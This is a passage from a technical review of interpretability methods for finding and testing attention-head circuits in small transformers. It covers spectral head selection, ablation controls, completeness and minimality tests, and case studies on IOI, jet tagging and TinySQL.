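These models had only six names to learn, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so they are much simpler than GPT-2 small. Still, they show that a task's logic does not determine which early heads a model needs. A layer-0 head can contribute directly to the answer in one model and affect it only through later layers in another.

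### Selecting heads by how varied their output is

Path patching requires a contrast between prompts and a known component to trace back from. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (May 2026) instead starts by measuring how much each head's output varies across prompts. A head that retrieves different words from different prompts should produce many different outputs, while one that always attends to the same position may produce nearly the same output.

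For each head, Xu collects the output at the position where the model has to answer and puts one prompt in each row of a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how strongly the outputs extend along different perpendicular directions. The participation ratio (PR) turns them into an effective number of directions:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

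If all outputs lie along one direction, PR is 1. If they spread evenly over 20 directions, it is 20. A 90:10 split between two directions gives 1.38. (Elsewhere, "participation ratio" usually means $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is never larger than Xu's version.)

Xu then adds up the values over saved checkpoints $t$ from training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\ 0)\,\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

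This favours heads whose output stays varied for much of training. Using the difference between a head's highest and lowest PR instead works badly for early heads in the Pythia models. The layer-0 heads start with a PR of about 60, because untrained heads spread their attention over all positions, and end at between 2 and 30. The difference is large even though their output has become less varied.

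The sum over training does not solve the problem entirely. In models with about a billion active parameters, the top of the ranking consists mostly of layer-0 and layer-1 heads that respond to content in general. To find heads for a particular task, Xu therefore adds a screen for attention patterns. It measures how much a head attends to a target position, such as the previous token or the token after an earlier occurrence, relative to other positions:

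$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. As written, the formula cannot give a value above 255 for one target in a 256-token sequence, yet Xu reports selectivities in the millions, so the calculation must have divided by the head's actual average attention to other positions. If so, a head with 16% of its attention on the target has a selectivity of 50 in a 256-token sequence.

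Xu assigns a head to a class if its selectivity is at least 30, but uses higher cut-offs to select heads for a circuit, 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads. Finally, Xu removes the selected heads together and compares the result with removing random heads from the same layers and with removing every head in those layers.

### Four heads in layer 0

Xu tested the method most thoroughly on a 51-million-parameter model with eight layers of 16 heads each, trained on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task. In the task, a secret code appears early in the prompt, and the model has to produce it when asked later. The code is one of 512 possible tokens.

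Four heads stood out between steps 200 and 1,000 of training: L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15. Their PR was between 1.6 and 2.8 at step 400 and peaked at 22–25 by step 1,000, out of a maximum of 32 for this model. L0H11's PR changed by 12, and every other head's by less than 10. Xu selected the four heads by the difference between their highest and lowest PR, not the sum over training. The method doesn't use correct answers, but it uses the position of the question and prompts built for the task, so it is not entirely independent of the task.

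At the question, the four heads put 14–27% of their attention on the position of the code, which gives selectivities from 42 to 95. No other layer-0 head exceeded 18. A cut-off of 30 would select all four heads, but a cut-off of 50 would select only L0H14 and L0H15. A layer-0 head gets no information from earlier heads about where the code is, but it can probably find the code anyway, because the codes come from a fixed list and the head can learn to recognise them.

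Xu then set heads to zero in the model at step 4,000:

| Layer-0 heads removed | Retrieval accuracy | Language-model loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| L0H3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| L0H14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| L0H15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15 | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| L0H0, L0H1, L0H5 and L0H7 (control) | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads one at a time produces drops that add up to 0.37, but removing all four together produces a drop of 0.69. The heads are therefore partly redundant, and someone testing them one at a time would probably keep L0H15 and might discard L0H3.

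Removing the control set raised the language-model loss almost as much as removing the four selected heads did, but left retrieval intact. Retrieval therefore depends more on the selected heads than on their neighbours. Removing a second, random set of layer-0 heads gave similar results to removing the control set, with an accuracy of 0.831.

Removing the whole layer lowers accuracy to 0.129. Without a control, this could be mistaken for strong evidence for any layer-0 head. But the loss also rises from 1.71 to 3.96, roughly the difference between choosing among 6 equally likely tokens and choosing among 53. Xu concludes from the small gap between 0.151 and 0.129 that the other 12 heads contribute essentially nothing to retrieval, but the gap is weak evidence because most of the accuracy had already been lost at 0.151. The control sets are better evidence, although they could miss redundancy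 among the other heads.

Late heads were not necessary in this model. Removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 left accuracy at 0.826. The early heads do the retrieval here, whereas in the IOI circuit they supply information that later heads use to find the name.

### The same training with other random seeds

Xu trained the same model from five more random starting points. The method picked different heads each time, and apart from the first seed, all of them were in the last three layers:

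| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

Xu states that the six models do the task with different heads and, in a figure caption, that removing another seed's heads has no effect. The results for seed 271 contradict this. At step 2,000, that model's accuracy was 0.526. Removing its own four selected heads lowered accuracy to 0.273, and removing the heads from seed 42 (L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15) lowered it to 0.251. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu describes these four heads as common to both models.

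That conclusion also goes too far, because Xu reports no layer-0 control for seed 271. The only control removed random heads from layers 6 and 7, which left accuracy at 0.518. It shows that the selected late heads matter more than their neighbours, but not whether the same is true of the selected layer-0 heads. Removing any four layer-0 heads might have done similar damage in this model, even though it did not for seed 42.

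The way heads are numbered gives another reason for doubt. The heads in a layer start from random weights, and swapping two heads' numbers would not change what the model computes, so there is no reason for L0H3 in one model to correspond to L0H3 in another. If each model relied on exactly four layer-0 heads, the chance of both using the same four numbers would be 1 in 1,820, but the chance that the set from seed 42 included at least one of the other model's four important heads would be 73%. A lucky overlap or general damage to layer 0 therefore seems more likely than a shared set of four. Removing several random sets of four layer-0 heads from the seed-271 model would help test this.

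If layer 0 contributes to retrieval in that model, the spectral method missed it. No layer-0 head had a PR change above 11, but the selected late heads reached only 9–11. Across the six models, heads that Xu did not select had changes of up to 14. The clear gap in the first model was therefore not typical, and a cut-off based on that gap would have selected no heads in the second model.

### An attention pattern does not establish a causal role

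The earlier example, in which heads that attend to the right name mattered in one model but not in another, comes from Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026), which reports the same problem with other patterns. A head's attention does not show whether a later component uses what the head adds, or whether the same information was already there.

Xu selected previous-token heads by the same attention criterion in three models and measured how removing them changed accuracy on IOI. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but rose by 6 in OLMo 1B and by 26 in OLMoE 1B-7B. Someone who knew about L2H2 and L4H11 in GPT-2 small would have good reason to include these heads in all three circuits, but would be right to do so only in Pythia.

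Selecting heads by their attention pattern can even turn up heads that hinder the task. Xu gave the models prompts of the form "Anna lives in Rome. Tom lives in Paris. Anna lives in", and selected heads that attend from the last token to the correct city. In Pythia 1B, the top five heads put roughly 30–40% of their attention on that city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Removing any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

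Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, a common default for heads that have nothing relevant to retrieve. Xu suggests that their output to the residual stream interferes with the task. Excluding heads of this type gave a new top five, which included the layer-0 head L0H2, and removing those five lowered accuracy to 32.8%. But the same filter failed in OLMo 1B, where most heads attend mainly to the first token, including three that helped with the task. Removing the heads selected with this filter changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

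Xu therefore recommends removing each selected head individually to see whether it helps, hinders or does nothing. This would have identified the harmful heads in Pythia, but individual tests alone would underestimate redundant heads like L0H3 in the 51-million-parameter model, whose removal lowered performance by only about one percentage point. Early heads need both individual and group tests, with several random sets of heads from the same layer for comparison. This comparison is just as important for the layer-0 heads in the two-layer SQL model discussed later.

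## Testing a selected set of heads

A high recovery score shows that a set of heads can do the task while the other heads are ablated. The set may still lack heads that the model uses, include unnecessary heads, or do no better than a random set of the same size, and each possibility needs its own test.

| Test | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Enough on its own | Ablate every head outside the set | Performance falls well short of the full model's |
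| Completeness | Remove the same heads from the set and from the full model | The set and the model respond differently |
| Minimality | For each head, look for a situation in which removing it matters | No such situation turns up |
| Matched random control | Repeat a test with random sets of the same size from the same layers | Random sets do about as well |
| Removal | Ablate the set and keep everything else | The model can still do the task |

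### Completeness

Wang and colleagues define completeness by removing a group of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A complete circuit has a small score for every subset $K$ of its heads. When $K$ is empty, the score is the gap between the circuit and the model.

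In the earlier four-head example, heads A, C and D together match the full model's logit difference of 4. Removing A reduces the set's logit difference to 0 but leaves the full model's at 4, because the model still has B. This gap shows that the set is incomplete.

The 26-head IOI circuit has about 67 million possible choices of $K$, so Wang and colleagues tried random groups, then whole classes such as the name movers, then a greedy search for large gaps. The random groups and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, which is large compared with the gap of 0.46 when nothing is removed and the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

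They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. The gap between its performance and the full model's was only 0.1, so it would look better than the 26-head circuit if recovery were the only test. Removing random groups of heads or whole classes showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

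Wang and colleagues could not interpret the groups that the greedy search found, because the groups mix heads from several classes. But all four groups they list include at least one previous-token head and one induction head. This may mean that GPT-2 small has other early components that can replace these heads, though nobody has identified any such components from this test.

### Minimality

A head passes the minimality test if removing it changes the result a lot once some group $K$ of other heads in the circuit has been removed, and fails if no such group exists. In the four-head model, B passes because removing it after A takes the logit difference from 4 to 0.

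Some results for the IOI circuit:

| Head | Heads already removed | Logit difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | L0H10, L3H0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| L0H10 | L0H1, L3H0 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| L2H2 | L4H11 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| L9H6 | L9H9, L10H0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| L9H0 | Name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Every head passed the test, since removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. The early heads L0H1 and L0H10 passed easily, but L9H0 only just reached 1%. L9H6 passed even though removing it improved the result, because the test measures only the size of the change.

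This test is lenient because each head needs only one suitable $K$ out of millions to pass, and Wang and colleagues did not check how large a change an irrelevant head would produce.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of their explanation. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the share was 0.4%. This supports the explanation, although they admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

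### Matched random controls

Yu and colleagues argue that the published IOI circuit misses important early heads. When they removed heads one layer at a time, accuracy dropped more for their own circuit's heads than for the published circuit's, especially in the lower layers. But their circuit has more heads in those layers, and removing more early heads would probably lower accuracy more even with randomly chosen heads.

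Xu uses a matched random control, which takes the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excludes the selected heads. If the set has four of the 16 heads in layer 0, there are 495 possible controls for that layer. If it has more than eight, too few other heads remain, and the control has to include some of the selected ones.

A single draw of control heads can be misleading. Xu considers one draw adequate when the control has a small effect, but recommends at least five when the effect is large or surprising. Even 20 draws give only a coarse result, because a selected set that is no better than the controls would still beat all 20 about once in 21 tries.

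The result can also depend on how the controls are matched. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tests sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model against 20 layer-matched controls and 20 that also match how much the heads attend to the image. One set beat all the attention-matched controls but not all the layer-matched ones. A stricter match is not always a harder test, so it is worth reporting results for both.

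### Removing the set

Yu and colleagues consider sampling groups of heads too unreliable for testing completeness, so they remove the whole circuit and measure the remaining model's accuracy. This takes one ablated run per prompt, but the result is easy to misread.

On IOI, Yu and colleagues found that the model was right 50.6% of the time without ACDC's circuit, which is about chance. The circuit would pass on that result, but on its own it did hardly better than chance in the same zero-ablation test. On a grammar task with two possible answers, removing one of their own circuits left the model with 21.0% accuracy. This is well below chance, so the remaining components still distinguished right answers from wrong ones but usually produced the wrong one.

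*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes increasing numbers of the highest-scoring connections and compares the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. It then repeats the circuit search on what is left and finds no strong backup circuit.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these criteria into statistical tests for circuits made of connections. They applied the tests to two models compiled from programs, where the correct circuit is known, and to four circuits previously discovered in trained models.

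Their equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt. If $s$ is the score, the hypothesis is

$$\left|P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

This is very strict. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.99 on every prompt would fail if the model always had 4.

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. Unlike accuracy, the test can detect information that now favours the wrong answer.

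To test whether a circuit is minimal, Shi and colleagues add a random path to it and measure the effect of removing one of the new connections. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to learn how much removing an unnecessary connection typically matters. Removing any of the circuit's own connections should have a larger effect than at least 90% of those removals. The circuit fails if the test finds a connection that falls short of this threshold, after a correction for testing many connections.

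| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four discovered circuits passed all three tests. According to the main text, the documentation circuit passed the minimality test, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections were significant. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the year-comparison circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did on 3–10%.

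A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a problem, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

They also ran more forgiving tests against 100 random circuits. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show with 95% confidence that it is better than 90% of random circuits. The IOI and year-comparison circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail the strict tests.

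Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. But when the random circuits could include the selected connections, removing the documentation circuit was no longer clearly more damaging. When values from corrupted prompts replaced those of the removed connections, removing the IOI or year-comparison circuit did more damage than removing everything. This did not happen with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues advise against judging a circuit by its removal effect alone.

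### A worked case with 16 heads

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) applied several of these tests to a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The model separates top-quark jets from background jets, which come from lighter quarks or gluons. It has 1.3 million parameters and four layers of four heads, followed by two more attention layers that were not part of the selection. Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a random top-quark jet scores higher than a random background jet. The full model scores 0.979, and chance is 0.5.

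Each head's effect was measured by setting it to zero in models from five training seeds and averaging the drop in logit difference. L0H1 (1.49) and L1H3 (1.47) had the largest effects, followed by L0H2, L1H0, L1H1 and L3H3. These six heads were selected as the circuit, although 12 of the 16 heads had statistically significant effects.

Rai and Ganguly report the same top six heads in every seed, in varying order. This is surprising because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. There are 96 ways to choose two heads from layer 0, three from layer 1 and one from layer 3, so four more independent models would all match the first about once in 85 million tries. Something probably made the head numbering match across seeds, such as shared starting weights. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from five independent runs.

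The method Rai and Ganguly call path patching starts by copying one head's clean output into a corrupted run, which is denoising in the terms used earlier. L0H1 scored +4.25 and L3H3 +0.71, while the other four heads scored between −1.13 and −2.95. A second kind of corruption gave scores with the same signs. Rai and Ganguly interpret L0H1 as the main source of information, L0H2 as a secondary source, the three layer-1 heads as relays, and L3H3 as the head that reads out the result.

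The scores make the effects look larger than they are, because each score is a change in logit difference divided by −0.068, the average on clean inputs (0.021) minus the average on corrupted ones (0.089). L0H1's score of +4.25 is a change of only −0.29. They also measured how much patching an earlier head changes a later head's output, and L0H1 had the largest effects. That does not show how much the answer changes through the later head. They patched only the six selected heads, so there is no comparison with the other ten. The heads' roles are plausible but not well established.

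To test whether the six heads are enough, they kept L0H1 alone and then added the others one at a time:

| Head added | AUC | Share of full AUC | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.868 | 88.6% | 77% |
| L3H3 | 0.892 | 91.1% | 82% |
| L1H0 | 0.905 | 92.5% | 85% |
| L0H2 | 0.909 | 92.8% | 85% |
| L1H3 | 0.947 | 96.7% | 93% |
| L1H1 | 0.953 | 97.3% | 94% |

The last column subtracts 0.5 from both AUCs. This probably still overstates the selected heads' contribution, because the right baseline is the model with all 16 heads ablated, which Rai and Ganguly do not report. A simple classifier they trained on the particle embeddings, before any attention, reached 0.918, so a lot of the information is available without any of these heads.

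This test shows what each head adds in one particular order. It doesn't test whether the set is minimal, as Rai and Ganguly acknowledge. L1H3 adds far more than the two heads before it, perhaps because it depends on them, but the contributions could differ in another order. Testing all 64 subsets of the six heads would show how much order matters and whether a smaller set is enough.

They then compared the circuit with 200 random sets of six heads. The random sets had an average AUC of 0.869 (standard deviation 0.125), and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit, which puts it at the 96th percentile. The circuit would pass Shi and colleagues' test at the 90% level but not at 95%. Roughly 320 of the 8,008 possible sets are probably as good.

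The random sets were not matched to the circuit by layer. A matched set cannot avoid all the selected heads, because the circuit uses three of the four heads in layer 1. But only 95 other sets have the same number of heads in each layer, so testing all of them would have taken less work than testing the 200 random sets.

Finally, they removed heads in pairs to look for redundancy. Removing L0H1 and L0H2 separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.244, but removing both together lowered it by only 0.732. They interpret this as strong redundancy. However, the published totals imply that removing L0H2 alone also lowers it by 0.732. Likewise, for all three pairs in layer 1, removing both heads has the same effect as removing one of them, to within 0.001. The most likely explanation is a bug that removed only one head whenever both were in the same layer. Pairs from different layers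 do not show this pattern, and neither does the test that adds heads one at a time, where every addition changed the AUC.

### Why passing does not make a set unique

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival circuits in plain feed-forward networks, rather than transformers, that were small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to explain each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent explanations per circuit.

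The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the search found 3,209 valid circuits.

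Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit be sufficient on its own. Completeness and minimality tests would presumably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But they found that choosing the smallest circuit still leaves more than one candidate, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model may not need a unique explanation.

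In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 can each pass a removal test. They trained a mask to select a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96. Each circuit gave the right answer on every prompt, and removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%.

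These results seem to conflict, because removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model fails the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the thousands of connections outside both circuits interfere. If the outside connections interfere, a model can fail after losing a circuit even though it still contains other connections that could do the task on their own.

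Chen and colleagues conclude that several largely separate mechanisms for the same task coexist in the intact model. Their evidence comes from trained masks with everything else set to zero, but such masks can produce circuits that the model does not ordinarily use. They found an IOI circuit with just three connections, which is hard to reconcile with the chain of heads that Wang and colleagues traced.

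The low overlap also applies to connections, not heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so two circuits with more than 1,000 connections each could use mostly the same heads. Training a second mask with a penalty for reusing heads would more directly test whether a different set of heads could work as well as the selected one.

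## Worked example: a two-layer model that writes SQL

The two-layer model used to count connections in earlier sections, which has 16 heads per layer, comes from TinySQL. Harrasse and colleagues trained it to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They then selected heads with two methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and published the resulting lists, so anyone can check how much the selection depends on the method and on the data.

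### The model and its data

Each prompt contains a request in English and the definition of a database table, and the model has to write the matching query. There are five levels of difficulty:

| Data set | What the query involves | Example of the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| CS1 | Choosing columns from a table | SELECT salary FROM employees |
| CS2 | Sorting the results | SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC |
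| CS3 | Functions such as counting or taking a maximum | SELECT COUNT(id) FROM employees GROUP BY department |
| CS4 | Filtering rows | SELECT salt FROM data WHERE salt LIKE '%z%' |
| CS5 | Joining two tables | SELECT name FROM workflow_templates JOIN pairs ON … |

A program generated 100,000 examples for each data set from 200 table names, 300 column names and 50 sentence patterns. Each table has 2 to 12 columns.

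In the simplest version of the data, the request uses the same names as the table definition. Harrasse and colleagues changed names in either the request or the definition and found that the model took table names from the definition but column names from the request. Taking column names from the request works only when the names match, so they made versions in which synonyms replace 80% of the table names and half of the column names in the request, such as "earnings" for a column called "salary". All the circuits below come from models trained on the synonym versions.

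Before this training, the two-layer model never wrote a correct query. Afterwards, separate models, each trained on one data set, wrote exactly correct queries for 93.0% of CS1 prompts, 92.0% of CS2 prompts and 85.6% of CS3 prompts. The model trained on CS1 also kept most of its story-telling ability, scoring 92% on story-telling tasks compared with 95% before training.

All of these models started from the same trained weights and learned SQL in one pass through the data at a low learning rate. L0H3 in one model and L0H3 in another are therefore modified copies of the same head, which would not be true of models trained from different random seeds. This makes it reasonable to compare head numbers between the SQL models, but any agreement may come from the shared starting weights rather than from SQL.

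### What the corrupted prompts change

One CS1 prompt asks for "the type and date from the orders table" and defines a table called orders with the columns type and date. The answer is "SELECT type, date FROM orders". Harrasse and colleagues made corrupted prompts by replacing one item with a random word and leaving the rest alone. For CS1 there were four such items:

- the table name in the request
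- a column name in the request
- the table name in the definition
- a column name in the definition

CS2 adds the sort column and sort direction. CS3 adds the column a function applies to and the word that indicates which function to use, so it has eight items in all.

These contrasts pick out heads that handle names, sorting and functions. They cannot pick out a head that only helps the model write "SELECT" or "FROM", because such a head does the same thing on both prompts. But the later test zeroes the removed heads, which does take away that head's contribution. The search and the test therefore cover slightly different behaviours, and the selected heads could fail to recover some of the accuracy because heads for fixed SQL syntax are missing.

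### From connections to a list of heads

Harrasse and colleagues turned EAP scores into a set of heads as follows:

1. For each item, make 15 batches of 100 clean and corrupted prompt pairs.
2. Score the connections in each batch and keep the top ten.
3. For CS1 and CS2, keep only connections that make the top ten in all 15 batches. For CS3, require 80% of batches, which is 12 of the 15.
4. Do this four times for each item, with and without synonyms for table names and for column names.
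5. Pool the surviving connections from every item and list the heads attached to them.

The measure behind the scores is

$$L = \frac{\ell(\text{clean prompt, connection patched}) - \ell(\text{corrupted prompt})}{\ell(\text{clean prompt}) - \ell(\text{corrupted prompt})}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score on the task. If the model scores 8 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and patching a connection lowers the clean score to 3, then $L$ is 1/6. Values near 0 mark essential connections, and values near 1 mark connections that hardly matter.

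Requiring heads to recur across batches is a sensible precaution. When Harrasse and colleagues patched individual prompts, the results varied a lot, even between prompts that all had a three-column table and asked for its first column. However, recurring in 15 batches only shows that a head's score is stable. If a layer-0 head changes where a layer-1 head attends, EAP would underestimate it in every batch.

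Pooling the runs makes the final sets of heads large. The procedure runs 16 times for CS1, 24 times for CS2 and 32 times for CS3, and a head is included if any of its connections survives in any run. This favours layer 0, whose heads have far more outgoing connections than those in layer 1. CS3 also has a looser rule that keeps more connections, so the procedure is not quite the same for all three data sets.

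To test the sets, Harrasse and colleagues set every other head to zero and measured the recovered accuracy. They compared this with the average for random sets of similar size:

| Trained on | Tested on | Layer-0 heads kept | Layer-1 heads kept | Recovered accuracy | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 | CS1 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 85.4% | 54.55% |
| CS3 | CS1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 14 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 15 | 97.6% | 82.76% |
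| CS3 | CS2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 15 | 74.6% | 57.83% |
| CS3 | CS3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 11, 13, 14 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 15 | 78.3% | 66.66% |

The selected sets beat the random ones by between 12 and 31 percentage points. The highest score in the table, 97.6%, comes from a set of 19 heads, but that is well over half the model's heads, and random sets of that size already recover 82.76%. The 14 heads selected in the CS1-trained model are more impressive because, although they score lower, their advantage over random sets is more than twice as large.

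The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because Harrasse and colleagues do not report how many random sets they drew, how much the results varied, or whether the random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. If they drew from all 32 heads without matching layers, a random set of 19 would have 9.5 heads in layer 0 on average, while the selected set has 12. Some of the advantage could then come from keeping more heads in layer 0, regardless of which ones.

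Random sets this large also contain many of the selected heads. A random 19 of the 32 heads would include about 11 of the selected 19 on average, and a random 14 would include about 6 of the selected 14. This overlap probably explains part of the random sets' high accuracy, and it means the comparison understates how much the selected heads matter. A cleaner control was available for the CS1-trained model. Its eight selected layer-0 heads leave exactly eight others, and there are 210 ways to choose six unselected heads from layer 1, so 210 control sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit and share none with it. The CS3-trained model's selected layer-0 sets are too large to leave enough unselected heads for such a control.

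The paper gives no formula for "recovered accuracy", so its meaning is also uncertain. One of the SAE circuits described below recovers 87.67% on CS3, but the full model writes an exactly correct query for only 85.63% of CS3 prompts with synonyms. The percentages may be relative to the full model's accuracy or include credit for partly correct queries.

### The second route, through sparse autoencoders

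Harrasse and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads and on the activations of the MLPs. Each SAE has four times as many features as its input has dimensions, and it reconstructs each input using 16 of them. The reconstructions leave less than 5% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so they are fairly accurate substitutes for the originals.

The selection then has four steps:

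1. Record the activations at one token position on many prompts.
2. Convert them to SAE features.
3. Keep only the top-ranked features and compare the model's output with its normal output. Add more features until the two are similar enough or stop getting closer.
4. Work out which heads and MLP neurons the kept features come from, and keep enough of these components to reach a target share $\tau$ of the total.

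For the last step, the paper gives

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \left|\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i}{A} - \tau\right|$$

where $A$ is the sum of all the $a_i$. Suppose four components have sizes 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the target share is 0.8. The first component alone has a share of 0.5 and the first two have 0.8, so the method keeps two. The paper defines $a_i$ as the size of a *feature*, though, and does not fully explain how it gets from there to components. An appendix describes averaging over the features' contributions to each head's output.

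Step 3 checks that the features matter to the model's output, but step 4 ranks heads by the size of their outputs. A head with large outputs could therefore rank above one whose smaller outputs matter more to the answer. The method also uses no corrupted prompts, so unlike EAP, it can select heads that do the same thing on every prompt.

Six circuits came out of it:

| Trained on | Tested on | Layer-0 heads kept | "MLP neurons" kept | Recovered accuracy |
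|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 | CS1 | 1, 3, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 | All in layer 0 | 80.64% |
| CS3 | CS1 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 846 in layer 0 | 85.71% |
| CS3 | CS2 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 | All in both layers | 81.41% |
| CS3 | CS3 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 | All in layer 0 | 87.67% |
| CS4 | CS4 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15 | 750 in layer 0 | 82.19% |
| CS5 | CS5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13 | All in layer 0 | 70.00% |

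None of the six listed circuits includes a layer-1 head, and five include nothing in layer 1. Harrasse and colleagues say they set everything outside these circuits to zero. If so, those five circuits work as one-layer models, in which no head can use another head's output, and they still write most queries correctly.

Two other results in the same paper give good reason to doubt this. A separate comparison puts the overlap between the two routes' heads in layer 1 at 50–62.5%, which is impossible if the SAE circuits have no heads there. And when Harrasse and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with averages over 200 examples while keeping all the heads, they found that the MLPs in both layers mattered on CS3, yet the SAE circuit for CS3 supposedly recovers 87.67% without the second layer's MLP. The simplest explanation is that some of the dashes in the published table mean "not part of this selection"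 rather than "removed", but nothing in the paper confirms this or rules it out.

A larger model gives another reason for caution. Harrasse and colleagues applied the logit lens to a 24-layer Qwen model, converting the residual stream into token scores after every layer to see how the prediction develops. On a prompt that asks for counts from a table called "orders", the SQL word COUNT was the top prediction from layer 16 through layer 21. The name "orders" ranked 166th after layer 23 and first only after layer 24. They did not run this analysis on the two-layer model, but if names also become the top prediction late in that model, removing its whole second layer should do serious damage.

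### What 846 neurons amount to

The number 846 is hard to interpret without the width of the MLP, which the paper doesn't give. In Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to software for training autoencoders, the MLP output of the one-layer TinyStories model is 1,024 numbers wide. The two-layer model appears to have the same width. A layer of width $d$, with the usual four times as many hidden neurons, has about $12d^2$ weights, or 12.6 million when $d$ is 1,024. This is close to the 12 million difference between the two models, whose names give their sizes as 21 million and 33 million parameters. Each MLP therefore probably has 4,096 hidden neurons.

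But 846 is not a share of those 4,096. Harrasse and colleagues also report what percentage of the model each SAE circuit uses, and one formula reproduces these percentages almost exactly:

$$\text{share of model} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\text{heads kept}}{32} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\text{layer-0 MLP neurons kept}}{1{,}024}$$

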